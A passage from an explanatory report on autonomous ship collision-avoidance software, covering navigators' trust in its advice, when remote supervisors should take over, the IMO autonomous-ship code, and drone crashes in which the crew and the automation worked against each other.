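Without the change cost, the planner eases the turn from 30° to 15°. If radar noise then raises the estimated risk at 15° from 6.0 to 7.5, the total cost of that course rises to 10.5 and the planner turns back to 30°. With the change cost, it holds 30° both times. Once the other vessel has passed and the collision risk is zero, the total cost is 6.0 for holding 30°, 4.5 for easing to 15° and 3.0 for returning to the route, so the ship returns in a single turn. The change cost acts much like hysteresis in aircraft advice and can likewise delay a necessary turn.

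A penalty on course changes can also conflict with Rule 8 by discouraging the large first turn that the rule calls for. The effect depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the turn. The table compares one 30° turn with six turns of 5°.

| How the cost grows | One 30° turn | Six 5° turns |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the angle | 900 | 150 |
| In proportion to the angle | 30 | 30 |
| With the square root of the angle | 5.5 | 13.4 |

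*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) describes a planner for autonomous surface vehicles that uses a nonlinear penalty on course and speed changes to favour manoeuvres that other vessels can readily observe. Engineers often use squared penalties because they are easy to optimise, but a squared penalty would favour the succession of small alterations that Rule 8 warns against. A square-root penalty is lower for one clear turn than for several small ones. A designer could also exclude very small turns from the candidate manoeuvres.

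*Warm-Started Optimized Trajectory Planning for ASVs* (2019) gives separate weights to the energy a manoeuvre uses and how observable it is, so the designer decides how much extra fuel to use for a clearer signal. *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (2019) penalises changes in course or speed to make the planner less sensitive to noise. It also requires more clearance when a manoeuvre departs from the rules, because the other crew will not be expecting it.

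### Different settings in the same traffic

These weights and distances are settings, and two ships with the same software may have different ones. Weber and colleagues simulated the effects of such differences in a study for Lighthouse, which runs a shipping research programme for the Swedish Transport Administration. They mainly used Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), an advice system that the Finnish company Wärtsilä was developing for crewed ships. AIM normally suggests a change of course or speed, and the navigator decides whether to accept it. In most of the simulations, the software accepted its own suggestions, which Wärtsilä did not intend it to do in service.

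One setting determined how long before the closest point of approach AIM would act. In the same three-ship encounter off the Danish island of Anholt, Weber and colleagues tried settings of 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes and looked at AIM's suggestions for the give-way ship. A later start should call for a larger turn, as in the example above, but the suggestions also differed in kind. A crew who knew which software the other ship had would therefore still not have known what to expect. A nearby buoy, which AIM marked as dangerous, probably influenced the suggestions too.

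Another setting was the safety domain, a zone around the ship that other vessels should not enter. In one crossing, a container ship had a zone reaching 0.37 nautical miles ahead, while the zone of the tanker it had to avoid reached 1.0 nautical mile. The container ship was on course to pass 0.5 nautical miles in front of the tanker. The encounter then developed in this order:

1. AIM on the container ship at first saw no danger, then wavered between danger and no danger.
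2. As the ships came closer, it turned the container ship to starboard.
3. The new track entered the tanker's larger zone, so the tanker turned sharply to starboard, although it was the stand-on vessel.
4. The container ship, now free to keep the tanker just outside its own smaller zone, turned to port.

Weber and colleagues describe the container ship as "chasing" the tanker. An operator supervising either ship would have seen the advice change because the other ship reacted to it, even though the sensors were working properly. In the overtaking simulations, the ship being overtaken should have held its course and speed, but it never did. All the head-on encounters ended safely. In those encounters, both ships had smaller zones on the port side, which favoured the port-to-port passing that the rules require.

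### Planners without a memory

When AIM changes a ship's route, it also uses the new route as the starting point for its next calculation and no longer takes the original encounter into account. In one simulation, two ships turned to avoid each other, and the software on one then classed the encounter as a new crossing in which that ship had to give way. The other ship's software detected no conflict because its new route was clear of traffic. That ship reached a waypoint and turned to port just as the first was manoeuvring again. Both systems kept recalculating and risked never finding a solution. This resembles the livelock between drones, though each ship was following a complete route instead of a moving band. A planned route gives steady advice only if the software has a sound basis for keeping it.

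Weber and colleagues suggest that an autonomous ship may need to wait while another vessel is turning quickly, because that vessel's momentary heading is a poor guide to where it will end up. Waiting would prevent some needless reactions, but the rule would need an exception for a vessel turning towards the ship at close range. The planner in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* uses a state machine, which records which rule applies to each encounter and switches to another rule only under set conditions.

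The Swedish team also used a much simpler program, SHIPMAN, for comparison. In a crossing, it waits until the other vessel is 30 ship lengths away and then steers for a point five lengths behind it. For a ship 169 m long, that means turning when the other vessel is about 2.7 nautical miles away and passing about 850 m astern. Aiming behind the other vessel produces the obvious turn that Cockcroft and Lameijer recommend. But SHIPMAN is sometimes too steady, because its stand-on ships always hold their course and speed, even when Rule 17 would oblige them to act.

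Weber and colleagues then ran the software in three-ship encounters that human navigators had handled in an earlier project. The navigators' tracks were orderly. Some combinations of software and settings, including a mixture of SHIPMAN and AIM with its default safety domain, produced similar tracks, but others produced erratic ones. The team compared the tracks by eye, without measuring reversals or extra distance, and tested only a few settings of unfinished software. The weather was calm and the data almost perfect, so the software would probably be less predictable in real conditions.

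These results give operators good reason to question a suggestion. In one case, AIM labelled its own default manoeuvre as contrary to the COLREGs but still carried it out in automatic mode. Rejecting that advice would have been sound judgement, whatever the operator thought of the system overall.

### Nineteen navigators with a second opinion

The earlier project, reported in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022), shows what people did when they could choose. It put 19 Swedish navigators on simulated ship bridges. Seven were final-year students, and the others included officers, pilots and teachers. Each took part in three encounters of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without. Three people at a time steered the three ships in the same traffic, and the researchers then interviewed them together.

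AIM's suggestion usually matched the plan the navigator had already made. The navigators then treated it as confirmation, and one called the system a "buddy". They also valued a function that simulated a manoeuvre on the chart, showing where each ship would be. They used it to see the consequences of a turn and to estimate when they could return to their route, and then made the decision themselves.

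When AIM's first suggestions conflicted with their plan, navigators generally criticised the suggestions strongly and soon disregarded the system. Some called it potentially dangerous. Navigators seemed more tolerant of a later mismatch if the early suggestions had matched their plan.

The early rejections look more like a result of trust based on first impressions than of overload. The researchers had set AIM to look 20 to 24 minutes ahead and had designed each encounter to be manageable for one officer. The navigators had also started with a neutral or positive attitude to automated advice. First impressions can lead a navigator to ignore good advice after one poor suggestion, or to accept poor advice after several good ones.

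The navigators also objected to AIM's assumption that other ships would keep their course and speed, and to its failure to consider how those ships would have to respond to one another. When asked about seamanship, they described it as an overview of the traffic that includes how one's own actions affect others, and all agreed that AIM lacked it. These limitations are a sound reason to check AIM's suggestions, especially when a person is steering the other ship and may turn at any moment.

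Aylward and colleagues report themes from interviews. They do not count how many suggestions the navigators accepted, or compare the distances between ships after navigators accepted or rejected a suggestion, so the study cannot show whether rejecting the advice made the traffic safer. The participants were also on a bridge with a view of the sea, whereas a remote operator would see it only through cameras.

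Several of the navigators called AIM a "black box" and wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions. They knew that more information could overload them but still argued for getting it.

### Explaining one manoeuvre by comparing it with another

Jose and colleagues tested contrastive explanations, which give the reason a planner chose one manoeuvre over a particular alternative. A complete account of the planner's calculation would be too long to read on the bridge. Their software compares how the planner scored the two manoeuvres on each criterion and finds the criterion on which the chosen one has the greatest advantage. It then states that advantage in a short sentence, for example that the chosen course keeps the other vessel further away.

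In the worked choice above, holding 30° is better than easing to 15° by 2.0 on collision risk and 1.5 on change of course, so the software would mention the risk. It would not mention that the 15° course stays closer to the route, because the method uses only costs on which the chosen manoeuvre is better. An officer deciding whether to reject a manoeuvre also needs to know its disadvantages, although the map shows some of them.

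Four experienced deck officers watched videos of four encounters involving an 8 m boat. The display gave two explanations of the proposed manoeuvre. One compared it with the original route, and the other compared it with an alternative, such as a turn the other way. The officers could pause and rewind the videos before accepting or declining the proposal.

All four officers accepted the software's proposals in the two encounters with a single vessel. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three declined because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs, which the software could not negotiate. One officer declined in the last encounter, which involved two crossing vessels.

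The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system. They were less sure that the explanations gave enough information for a decision, and their ratings suggested extra workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the track on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues did not include a comparison without explanations or score the officers' decisions, so they could not measure whether accuracy improved. They also warn that the novelty of the display may have raised the ratings.

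A larger survey has a similar gap. Jirak and colleagues (*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, 2026) showed 66 maritime professionals and students a simple encounter and a crowded one. Respondents first said what they would do, then saw an assistant's decision with scores for the importance of speed and rudder. Their trust was moderate and hardly differed between the two encounters. Most did not change their minds, but they had little reason to, because the assistant was always right and they had mostly given the expected answers themselves. Many worried that junior officers would rely too much on such a system and stop learning to judge traffic themselves.

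### A controlled test of transparent advice

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) did measure accuracy, in an experiment on uninhabited vehicles. For each of 120 missions, 193 people, mostly students, chose between two vehicles. Software recommended one after weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Participants had 60 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation, and had to say whether the information behind it was accurate.

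All participants saw the software's final scores as bars, and half also saw the values used to calculate them. For example, if a storm would add 14 minutes to a journey but the software had added only 10, the detailed display showed the 10, which participants could compare with the figure on the map. The basic display showed only the resulting total.

| Result | Basic display | Detailed display |
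|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice and judged its information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Mean time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The detailed display improved accuracy when the advice was correct. Most of the gain came from participants whose software was reliable in only 65% of missions. They did worse than people with 90% reliable software when using the basic display, but about as well when using the detailed one. Part of the improvement may have come from the second question, since the detailed display showed directly whether the software had left something out.

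The detailed display did not help people reject wrong advice. Among participants who had it, those with the less reliable software rejected 76% of wrong recommendations, and those with the more reliable software rejected 65%. Gegoff and colleagues think the group with the more reliable software examined the details less closely because the software was usually right. The researchers did not track where participants looked, so this group may instead have looked at the details and misunderstood them.

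Workload fell slightly, despite the additional information. Trust did not differ between the displays but depended on the software's reliability, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable software and 2.30 for the less reliable. In the sonar experiment, by contrast, explaining the software's false-alarm rate raised trust without making people more accurate, so a designer who measured only trust would have chosen the less helpful explanation.

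The participants were novices who knew that their task was to check the software, and none of them had to steer a ship at the same time. Still, the result is consistent with *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments which found that showing people how automation works generally helped them. When people were responding to proposals or supervising automation, their performance and situation awareness tended to improve without extra workload. The results varied with the task and the display, and none of the experiments was maritime.

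The detailed display probably worked because people could check the explanation against the map. A ship's display could allow the same kind of check by showing the course and speed assumed for each nearby vessel. If it shows a ferry going straight on, but the navigator knows that the ferry always turns at the next buoy, the navigator has a specific reason to reject the software's suggestion.

### When there is time to read

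Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions in their experiment partly to its icons and bars, since earlier studies had mostly used text. At four words a second, two written explanations of 24 words each take 12 seconds to read. That matters little to one officer with 18 minutes available, but a remote pilot has only five seconds to respond to an initial resolution advisory.

Reading time also adds up when one operator supervises several ships. In the earlier example of six vehicles, adding 12 seconds of reading to every response would raise the operator's utilisation from 60% to 68% and the average wait from 68 seconds to 108. If a graphical display instead saved 4.5 seconds per response, as in the experiment, utilisation would fall to 57% and the wait to about 57 seconds.

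Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on request, or only in complex encounters. Operators have the least time to read in complex encounters, so their software prepares the explanation in advance. It simulates the encounter in five-second steps and explains the first manoeuvre that is expected to take the vessel off its route. The operator can then study the proposal before deciding whether to approve it or take control. But if another vessel turns in the meantime, the explanation may describe a manoeuvre that is no longer planned. The display would have to withdraw the explanation and show the reason, or the operator could approve a manoeuvre that the vessel does not make.

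## When the supervisor of an autonomous ship should take over

An operator who has studied a ship's proposed manoeuvre must either let the ship carry it out or take control. Taking control can be risky even when done out of caution. The operator may interrupt a sound manoeuvre, and nearby crews who have begun to respond to one turn then have to respond to another.

### When supervision lowers the risk

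A human supervisor makes a ship safer only if needed takeovers prevent more accidents than unneeded takeovers cause. Five quantities determine this:

- *f* is the share of encounters in which the machine, left alone, would have an accident;
- *n* is the chance that the operator notices such a failure and takes over in time;
- *r* is the chance that the takeover then saves the ship;
- *k* is the share of all other encounters in which the operator takes over anyway;
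- *h* is the chance that one of these unneeded takeovers causes an accident.

Supervision lowers the risk when

*f* × *n* × *r* > (1 − *f*) × *k* × *h*

The left side is the number of accidents prevented per encounter, and the right side is the number caused. The table uses invented figures, and its columns differ only in the machine. In every column, the operator notices 90% of failures in time, saves the ship in two thirds of those cases and takes over in 5% of sound encounters. One unneeded takeover in 200 causes an accident.

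| In 100,000 encounters | Machine fails once in 1,000 | Machine fails once in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents without a supervisor | 100 | 20 |
| Failures noticed in time | 90 | 18 |
| Accidents prevented | 60 | 12 |
| Unneeded takeovers | 4,995 | 4,999 |
| Accidents caused | 25 | 25 |
| Accidents with a supervisor | 65 | 33 |

The same operator makes the first ship safer but the second more dangerous, because the second ship's better machine has fewer failures to correct, while the operator interrupts just as many sound manoeuvres. With these figures, supervision makes no net difference to safety when the machine fails about once in 2,400 encounters.

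An alternative to removing the supervisor is to have them demand stronger evidence before taking over, which works like a higher alert threshold. In the earlier example of a detector for rare hazards, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% lowered the detection rate from 90% to 73%. If the supervisor's judgement follows the same curve, the second ship has about 15 accidents instead of 33. That is fewer than the 20 it would have without a supervisor, even though the supervisor misses more of the machine's failures.

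The model treats all accidents as equally serious and leaves out what the other crew might do to prevent one. Its most uncertain quantity is *h*, because once the operator has taken over, nobody can observe what the machine would have done.

### Fifty-six encounters in a Norwegian fjord

Researchers in Norway published an experiment in 2024 that measured both missed and unneeded interventions. They took eight difficult traffic situations from records of 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden, where the fjord is three to four nautical miles wide. On a simulated bridge, seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80 m container ship through all eight situations in random order.

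Each run began when the system notified the officer of a possible conflict. The officer then entered the bridge and saw a chart showing the original route and the system's proposed detour. The ship would start the manoeuvre one to two minutes after the notification unless the officer intervened. In some scenarios, the system proposed holding course and speed because the other vessel had to give way. The researchers had scripted all the proposals, and some were poor or even dangerous. Three experts independently assessed the proposals, and the researchers compared the officers' decisions with these assessments.

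Judging by the published totals, an intervention was necessary in four of the eight scenarios. One officer intervened in seven, the four that required it and three that did not. Another officer, who seemed to have a higher threshold for taking over, intervened only twice and so missed at least two of the four bad manoeuvres.

The officers generally did well when the traffic was simple and they could work out the system's reasoning from the chart. In one scenario, all seven rightly intervened. In another, five of the seven took over although the system's plan was sound. The traffic in that scenario was hard to interpret because a ferry that should have held its course gave way to a larger cruise ship.

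Two of those five takeovers led to a close-quarters situation, in which the vessels came dangerously near each other. The officers did not realise this and believed they had handled the encounter well. Unneeded takeovers can therefore do harm that the operator does not notice. Neither near miss ended in a collision, and two cases are too few to estimate *h*.

Several officers who intervened needlessly said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. They may have agreed with the system's planned turn and only wanted to start it sooner, but their takeovers would be recorded as rejections of the plan. The researchers suggest letting the operator approve a manoeuvre so that the ship can begin it at once, which would remove this reason for taking over.

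Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others, and they did not intervene noticeably less often. An operator's confidence that they understand a plan is therefore weak evidence that they are right to accept or reject it. But with only seven officers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

How readily an officer should take over also depends on how often the machine's proposals are bad. When half are bad, taking over readily makes sense, but in service the machine should fail far less often. If it failed in one encounter in 1,000, an officer who took over in three quarters of the others would make about 750 unneeded takeovers for each needed one. Officers would probably take over much less often in ordinary traffic, since the researchers chose difficult situations and the officers had never worked with the system.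 Still, an operator who learns to intervene in a simulator full of failures may intervene too often at sea.

### Trust before, during and after a turn

Operators may also become more inclined to take over as an encounter develops. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, examined how trust changed in 26 seafarers, including captains, officers and pilots. The seafarers watched a simulated 225 m bulk carrier meet a container ship crossing from starboard. The researchers told them the bulk carrier was autonomous, but a hidden, experienced ship operator was steering it according to a script.

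The carrier avoided the other ship in every run. It turned to starboard at the usual time, as the collision rules lead navigators to expect, or to port at the same time, contrary to the rules. In two further runs, it turned to starboard unusually early or at the last feasible moment. After each run, participants rated their trust at five stages: at the start, during routine navigation, when the carrier decided on a manoeuvre, during the manoeuvre and at the end.

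Song and colleagues analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model, a statistical method for repeated measurements of the same people. Leaving out the interactions between factors, the model has the form

trust rating = overall average + stage + manoeuvre + participant's background + participant's own tendency + unexplained remainder

The term for each participant accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others throughout. The table gives the main results. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect.

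| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust across the five stages | Differed (*p* = 0.024) |
| Trust across the four manoeuvres | Differed (*p* = 0.002) |
| Starboard or port turn at the usual time | Higher for starboard (*p* < 0.001) |
| Change over the stages, compared between manoeuvres | No significant difference (*p* = 0.725) |

Trust rose slightly during routine navigation, fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. Song and colleagues describe the fall as sharp, but average ratings for the five stages ranged only from 3.62 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Participants gave all five ratings after the encounter, so knowing how it ended may have influenced how they remembered feeling at the start.

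Average trust was lower for early and last-moment turns than for a starboard turn at the usual time, but Song and colleagues report a significant difference only between port and starboard turns. Their results therefore support their advice to follow the rules better than their advice to avoid turning too early or too late.

Differences between participants affected the ratings more than anything the ship did. Stage, manoeuvre and background together explained about 34% of the variation in ratings, and adding each participant's own tendency raised this to 77%. The seven Norwegian officers also differed greatly in how readily they intervened, so operators may respond quite differently to the same takeover rule.

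Song and colleagues did not vary how steadily the ship manoeuvred. It never turned back and forth, and its speed and course before the encounter were the same in every run. They recommend consistent and predictable behaviour, partly because participants who rated the ship as predictable, dependable and similar to a human navigator also tended to trust it more. This is a correlation between ratings, so it is still an inference that steadier manoeuvres would raise trust.

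The participants' lower trust during the turn may reflect the attention that a good supervisor should pay at a critical moment. Lower trust would be a problem only if it led operators to interrupt sound manoeuvres. The experiment could not test this because these participants could not take control either.

### One ship or three, 20 seconds or 60

Even an operator with well-calibrated trust may fail to act in time. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested this with 32 participants, some of them navigators and others video gamers. They varied five conditions:

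| Condition | Settings compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Available or unavailable | Worse performance without it |

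Each participant first dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the operator. They then dealt with a takeover, in which the operator had to detect the event and take control without being prompted. In the model, a handover makes *n* larger because the automation has already detected the problem. Handovers and takeovers are difficult to compare directly because the takeover always came second, when participants had had some practice.

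Giving an operator more vessels and less time can lower both *n* and *r*. The operator may be looking at another ship when the failure begins, and may then have too little time to choose a good manoeuvre. Putting three vessels under one operator can therefore make supervision harmful instead of useful, even if the operator makes no more unneeded takeovers. Having to answer a queue of other prompts as well would make this worse.

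The finding that boredom had a weak effect does not generalize to a normal watch, because the participants monitored quietly for thirty minutes rather than the several hours of a watch, and they knew they were in an experiment. Gamers coped about as well as navigators with these interventions, but a remote operator's job is broader and includes judging traffic, weather and the intentions of other crews over a whole voyage.

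### The time needed to understand the situation

A control system can hand over the helm instantly, but the operator needs longer to work out what is happening. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, suggesting that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The shorter time limit in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues was therefore close to the minimum for any takeover. The quickest intervention in the Norwegian fjord came after 15 seconds, which leaves little time to check the traffic.

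Captains on conventional ships report much longer times. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about times a junior officer had called them to the bridge. A captain resting in a cabin knows as little about the current traffic as an operator busy with another ship. The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes, and more experienced captains did not report shorter times.

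In the most stressful emergency they could remember, the captains needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available. These estimates come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator does not have to make. But a captain on the bridge can look out of the window and question the officer, whereas a remote operator depends more on the technology, as Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*.

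In the earlier crossing between a container ship and a tanker, a delay would force the container ship to turn more sharply. With six minutes left, it could pass one nautical mile from the tanker by turning 38°. If an operator received the alert then and needed three minutes to understand the situation, the ship would have to turn 90°.

To start the turn with six minutes left, the operator would need the alert at least nine minutes before the collision. An operator who was supervising six vessels and had to finish another task first would need about half a minute more, based on the average wait calculated earlier. The two ships would then be 3.9 nautical miles apart. Software can often identify a conflict at that distance on the open sea, but in a fjord no wider than that, a ferry that will cause the conflict may still be at its quay.

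### Alarms and handovers

Early alarms are less accurate at sea too, which is why the Norwegian researchers gave the officers only one to two minutes. A ship could instead give two alerts, as detect-and-avoid systems do. The first would signal that a difficult encounter was developing, and only the second would require a decision. The first would have to be quiet enough not to interrupt an operator who was resolving another ship's problem.

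The supervisor also needs to be able to understand the problem from the alarm. For the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains said the officer's handover had been effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages. Eleven called the alarms ineffective, while only one called the handover ineffective. Wróbel and colleagues note that an officer can pass on information outside the standard messages. The officer can say, for example, that a fishing boat has been behaving oddly, and can answer the captain's questions.

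A handover message could provide some of this information by stating:

- which vessel or fault the system cannot deal with;
- what the ship is doing now, and who has control;
- which manoeuvre it proposes, and which other vessels that manoeuvre takes into account;
- how long the operator has before the last safe moment to act.

The list of vessels would help the operator spot a boat that the system has missed. The Norwegian researchers also suggest a simulation of how the system predicts the encounter will develop. Swedish navigators valued a similar function, though an operator with 20 seconds would have no time to watch it.

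The ship must remain safe while the operator catches up. Christensen and colleagues propose a fallback manoeuvre, a short and cautious action that the ship carries out between the alert and the takeover. Their system works in three steps:

1. A fast monitor compares the camera picture with previous experience and raises an alert when something is unusual.
2. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, chooses one of several short paths that other software has already checked for open water. If it is uncertain, the vessel holds its position.
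3. The operator can take control with a joystick at any moment, and the joystick always has priority.

The second step deals with hazards whose meaning matters more than their position. Conventional avoidance software may steer around a small boat without recognising that its flag means divers are in the water. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that responded in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower models. The system also chose paths further from fires than methods that considered only geometry did. In a trial on the water, one vessel went through the whole sequence, from alert to operator control.

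The trial did not involve an operator supervising several vessels. Holding position also suits a small harbour craft much better than a large ship. A large ship needs a long distance to stop, and slowing down may endanger others whose crews expect it to hold its speed. Its safest fallback may be to continue a clear turn that nearby crews have already seen.

A supervisor can take over without steering the ship by hand. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control. Under strategic control, the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. Under tactical control, the operator influences the decisions of one ship's automation, for example by telling it to pass behind a ferry. Under direct control, the operator directly uses the ship's functions, such as steering. With a tactical instruction, the automation still watches for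 other vessels as it carries out the change, so an operator who has misread the traffic may do less harm than under direct control.

This suggests a rule for when to intervene. An operator who can name something the machine has missed, or a dangerous consequence of its plan, should act at once, through a tactical instruction if there is time and direct control if not. An operator who only wants the same manoeuvre sooner should approve it early. The hardest case is an operator who still does not understand the plan when time runs out. If the machine is working in conditions where its designers have tested it and it rarely fails, leaving it alone is probably safer. If it has reported that it is outside those conditions, the operator should have less confidence in its normal plan, and the fallback should already be under way. Nobody has yet tested this rule, and it would fail if the machine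 could not detect that it had left its tested conditions.

### What the international code requires

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships calls for operators to be able to override the system and to have ample time to understand the situation before they take control. The code applies to large cargo ships that trade internationally, according to MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*.

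Christensen and colleagues quote the 2024 draft of the code, which requires navigation automation to be "capable of being overridden at all times" and to let a person take control immediately. A ship that leaves its operational envelope, the limits within which it can operate safely, must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and operator. Because the navigation system may not change the voyage plan without human approval, Christensen and colleagues limit their fallback to short manoeuvres that leave the plan unchanged.

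A later draft, from February 2026, requires the navigation system to "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation" and the ship to have fallback operations for foreseeable faults, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* reports that the draft submitted for adoption has separate chapters on alert management, on manning, training and watchkeeping, and on remote operations. The wording of the adopted code may differ from these drafts.

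Letting an operator override the ship immediately can conflict with giving them enough time to understand the situation. The draft rules allow an operator to take control before understanding the traffic, but doing so may cause the kind of accident that supervision is meant to prevent. A designer can meet both requirements by keeping the override available at all times and alerting the operator early enough, with a safe fallback for encounters that develop too fast. The rules are largely goal-based, stating what a ship must achieve and leaving much of the method to its designers, so a company that wants one operator to supervise three ships would need its own evidence that the operator has enough time.

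As of October 2026, the code is in effect but not mandatory. In December, the organisation's Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish a working group to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will try out the code. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, work on a mandatory code should begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. This timetable conflicts with The Maritime Executive's report that the code could become mandatory as early as 2028.

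The legal position of remote operators also needs clarifying. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that an earlier review identified unresolved issues including the master's legal role, the responsibilities of remote operators and liability for automated decisions. The code partly settles the master's role by leaving overall responsibility with the master. But if the master is ashore and someone else operates the ship, both need to know who decides on a takeover when there is no time to consult.

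The experience-building phase could also help measure the quantities in the takeover model. Companies could record every takeover and the manoeuvre the machine had planned, then simulate that manoeuvre in the same traffic. The simulation could only estimate how the other crews would have responded, but comparing its outcome with the real one would help identify unneeded takeovers and the close calls they caused. To estimate how many failures operators miss, companies would also have to examine encounters in which nobody intervened.

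## Accidents in which operator and automation worked against each other

Until companies collect such records, accident reports are the main public evidence about takeovers outside the simulator. In the best-documented case, the pilot of a British military drone cut its engine when the aircraft was already climbing away from a failed landing.

### Watchkeeper WK050

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that lands automatically. The control station displays each stage of the landing. If the landing system does not register contact with the ground within a set time after touchdown, it aborts the landing and begins a go-around, climbing away for another attempt. The pilot can also abort manually.

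On 13 June 2018, a crew at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, were flying a Watchkeeper to train pilots as captains. The first pilot monitored the aircraft's systems, and the second handled the camera. Gusts across the runway had reached 15 knots, so the first pilot decided to land early in case the aircraft needed several attempts. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, use the Defence Safety Authority's investigation report to reconstruct what happened next. The times below count from the automatic abort.

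| Time | What the drone did | What the crew saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Flew at an angle to the runway to allow for the wind | The first pilot read out the landing stages, which appeared as expected |
| −3 s | Drifted away from the runway | The second pilot watched the drift on video; the air traffic controller reported a touchdown |
| 0 s | Registered no ground contact and aborted the landing | The video showed grass; nobody noticed the abort alert on another display |
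| 4 s | Continued its go-around | The first pilot commanded an abort, and the drone did not respond because it was already aborting |
| 6 s | Had climbed to about 40 ft | The first pilot pressed the engine-cut button twice |

The drone glided across a road and hit a tree about 900 m beyond its landing point. Lynch and colleagues say in one passage that the manual abort came four seconds after the automatic one, and in another that it came two seconds after. Only the four-second figure is consistent with their total of six seconds.

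According to the official report, quoted in UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, the engine cut caused the crash. If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its go-around, and they could have commanded another approach. Their manual abort was harmless because the drone was already going around. Similarly, some of the Norwegian officers took over to carry out a manoeuvre the ship was about to make anyway. But the Watchkeeper crew also cut the engine, which they could not undo.

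### Why cutting the engine made sense to the crew

Lynch and colleagues analyse the accident with the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In this model, information from the world activates a schema, a mental template built from past experience. The schema shapes what the person does and where they look next. This brings in new information, which may confirm or change the schema, and the cycle starts again.

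With the help of four specialists, Lynch and colleagues sorted the events in the official report into world, schema and action. The last few seconds went roughly as follows:

1. *World*: the controller reports a touchdown. *Schema*: the drone has landed. *Action*: the crew watch the video to see where it is going.
2. *World*: the video shows grass that appears to be stationary. *Schema*: the drone has landed on the grass, where the crew know from earlier trials that it loses speed quickly, so they need to cut the engine soon. *Action*: the first pilot aborts the landing and cuts the engine.

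Lynch and colleagues then drew up a second cycle for what should have happened, which differs from the first mainly in where the crew looks. In it, the controller's report leads the pilots to look for the next two landing stages, "ground contact" and "free roll". Instead they find the abort alert, along with a climb rate and an altitude that show the drone is flying.

The video was of little help in judging the landing because the camera was meant for surveillance and the crew had turned it backwards to protect the lens, as the procedure required. This may be why the second pilot first said the aircraft was drifting left when it was drifting right. Earlier landings at the airport had also strayed from the centreline, so the drift did not seem unusual at first.

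Training had not prepared the crew for this combination of events. The simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the real system had 760 possible failures and alerts. The simulator also could not show a drone leaving the runway on video while the landing system timed out. The control station held five people instead of the usual three, and the pilots could not tell who behind them had said "engine cut". The first pilot was in charge for training purposes, but an instructor was present, and it was unclear whether the pilot should have checked with the instructor first.

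Lynch and colleagues suggest a more prominent alert with a sound, and perhaps switching off the video during landing. The FAA's forest-fire experiment supports adding a sound, but even with one, its pilots took much longer to respond than the six seconds the Watchkeeper crew had. The crew needed less time in one respect, because they only had to refrain from pressing a button. Their analysis can't show whether a louder alert would have stopped the crew from pressing it. It relies on the official report, and they acknowledge that hindsight may have influenced their reading of it.

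Almost the reverse happened in an earlier Watchkeeper crash at the same airport, in October 2014. The landing system wrongly registered a landing while the drone was still on its final approach, and pitched it into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The crew had tried to override the automatic landing system in worsening weather, UAS Vision reports. A rule that crews should always leave the landing to the automation would therefore be too simple. After two further crashes in 2017, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised the "disproportionate level of complexity" that Watchkeeper crews faced (quoted by Janes).

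### Nogales: an engine stopped by a change of console
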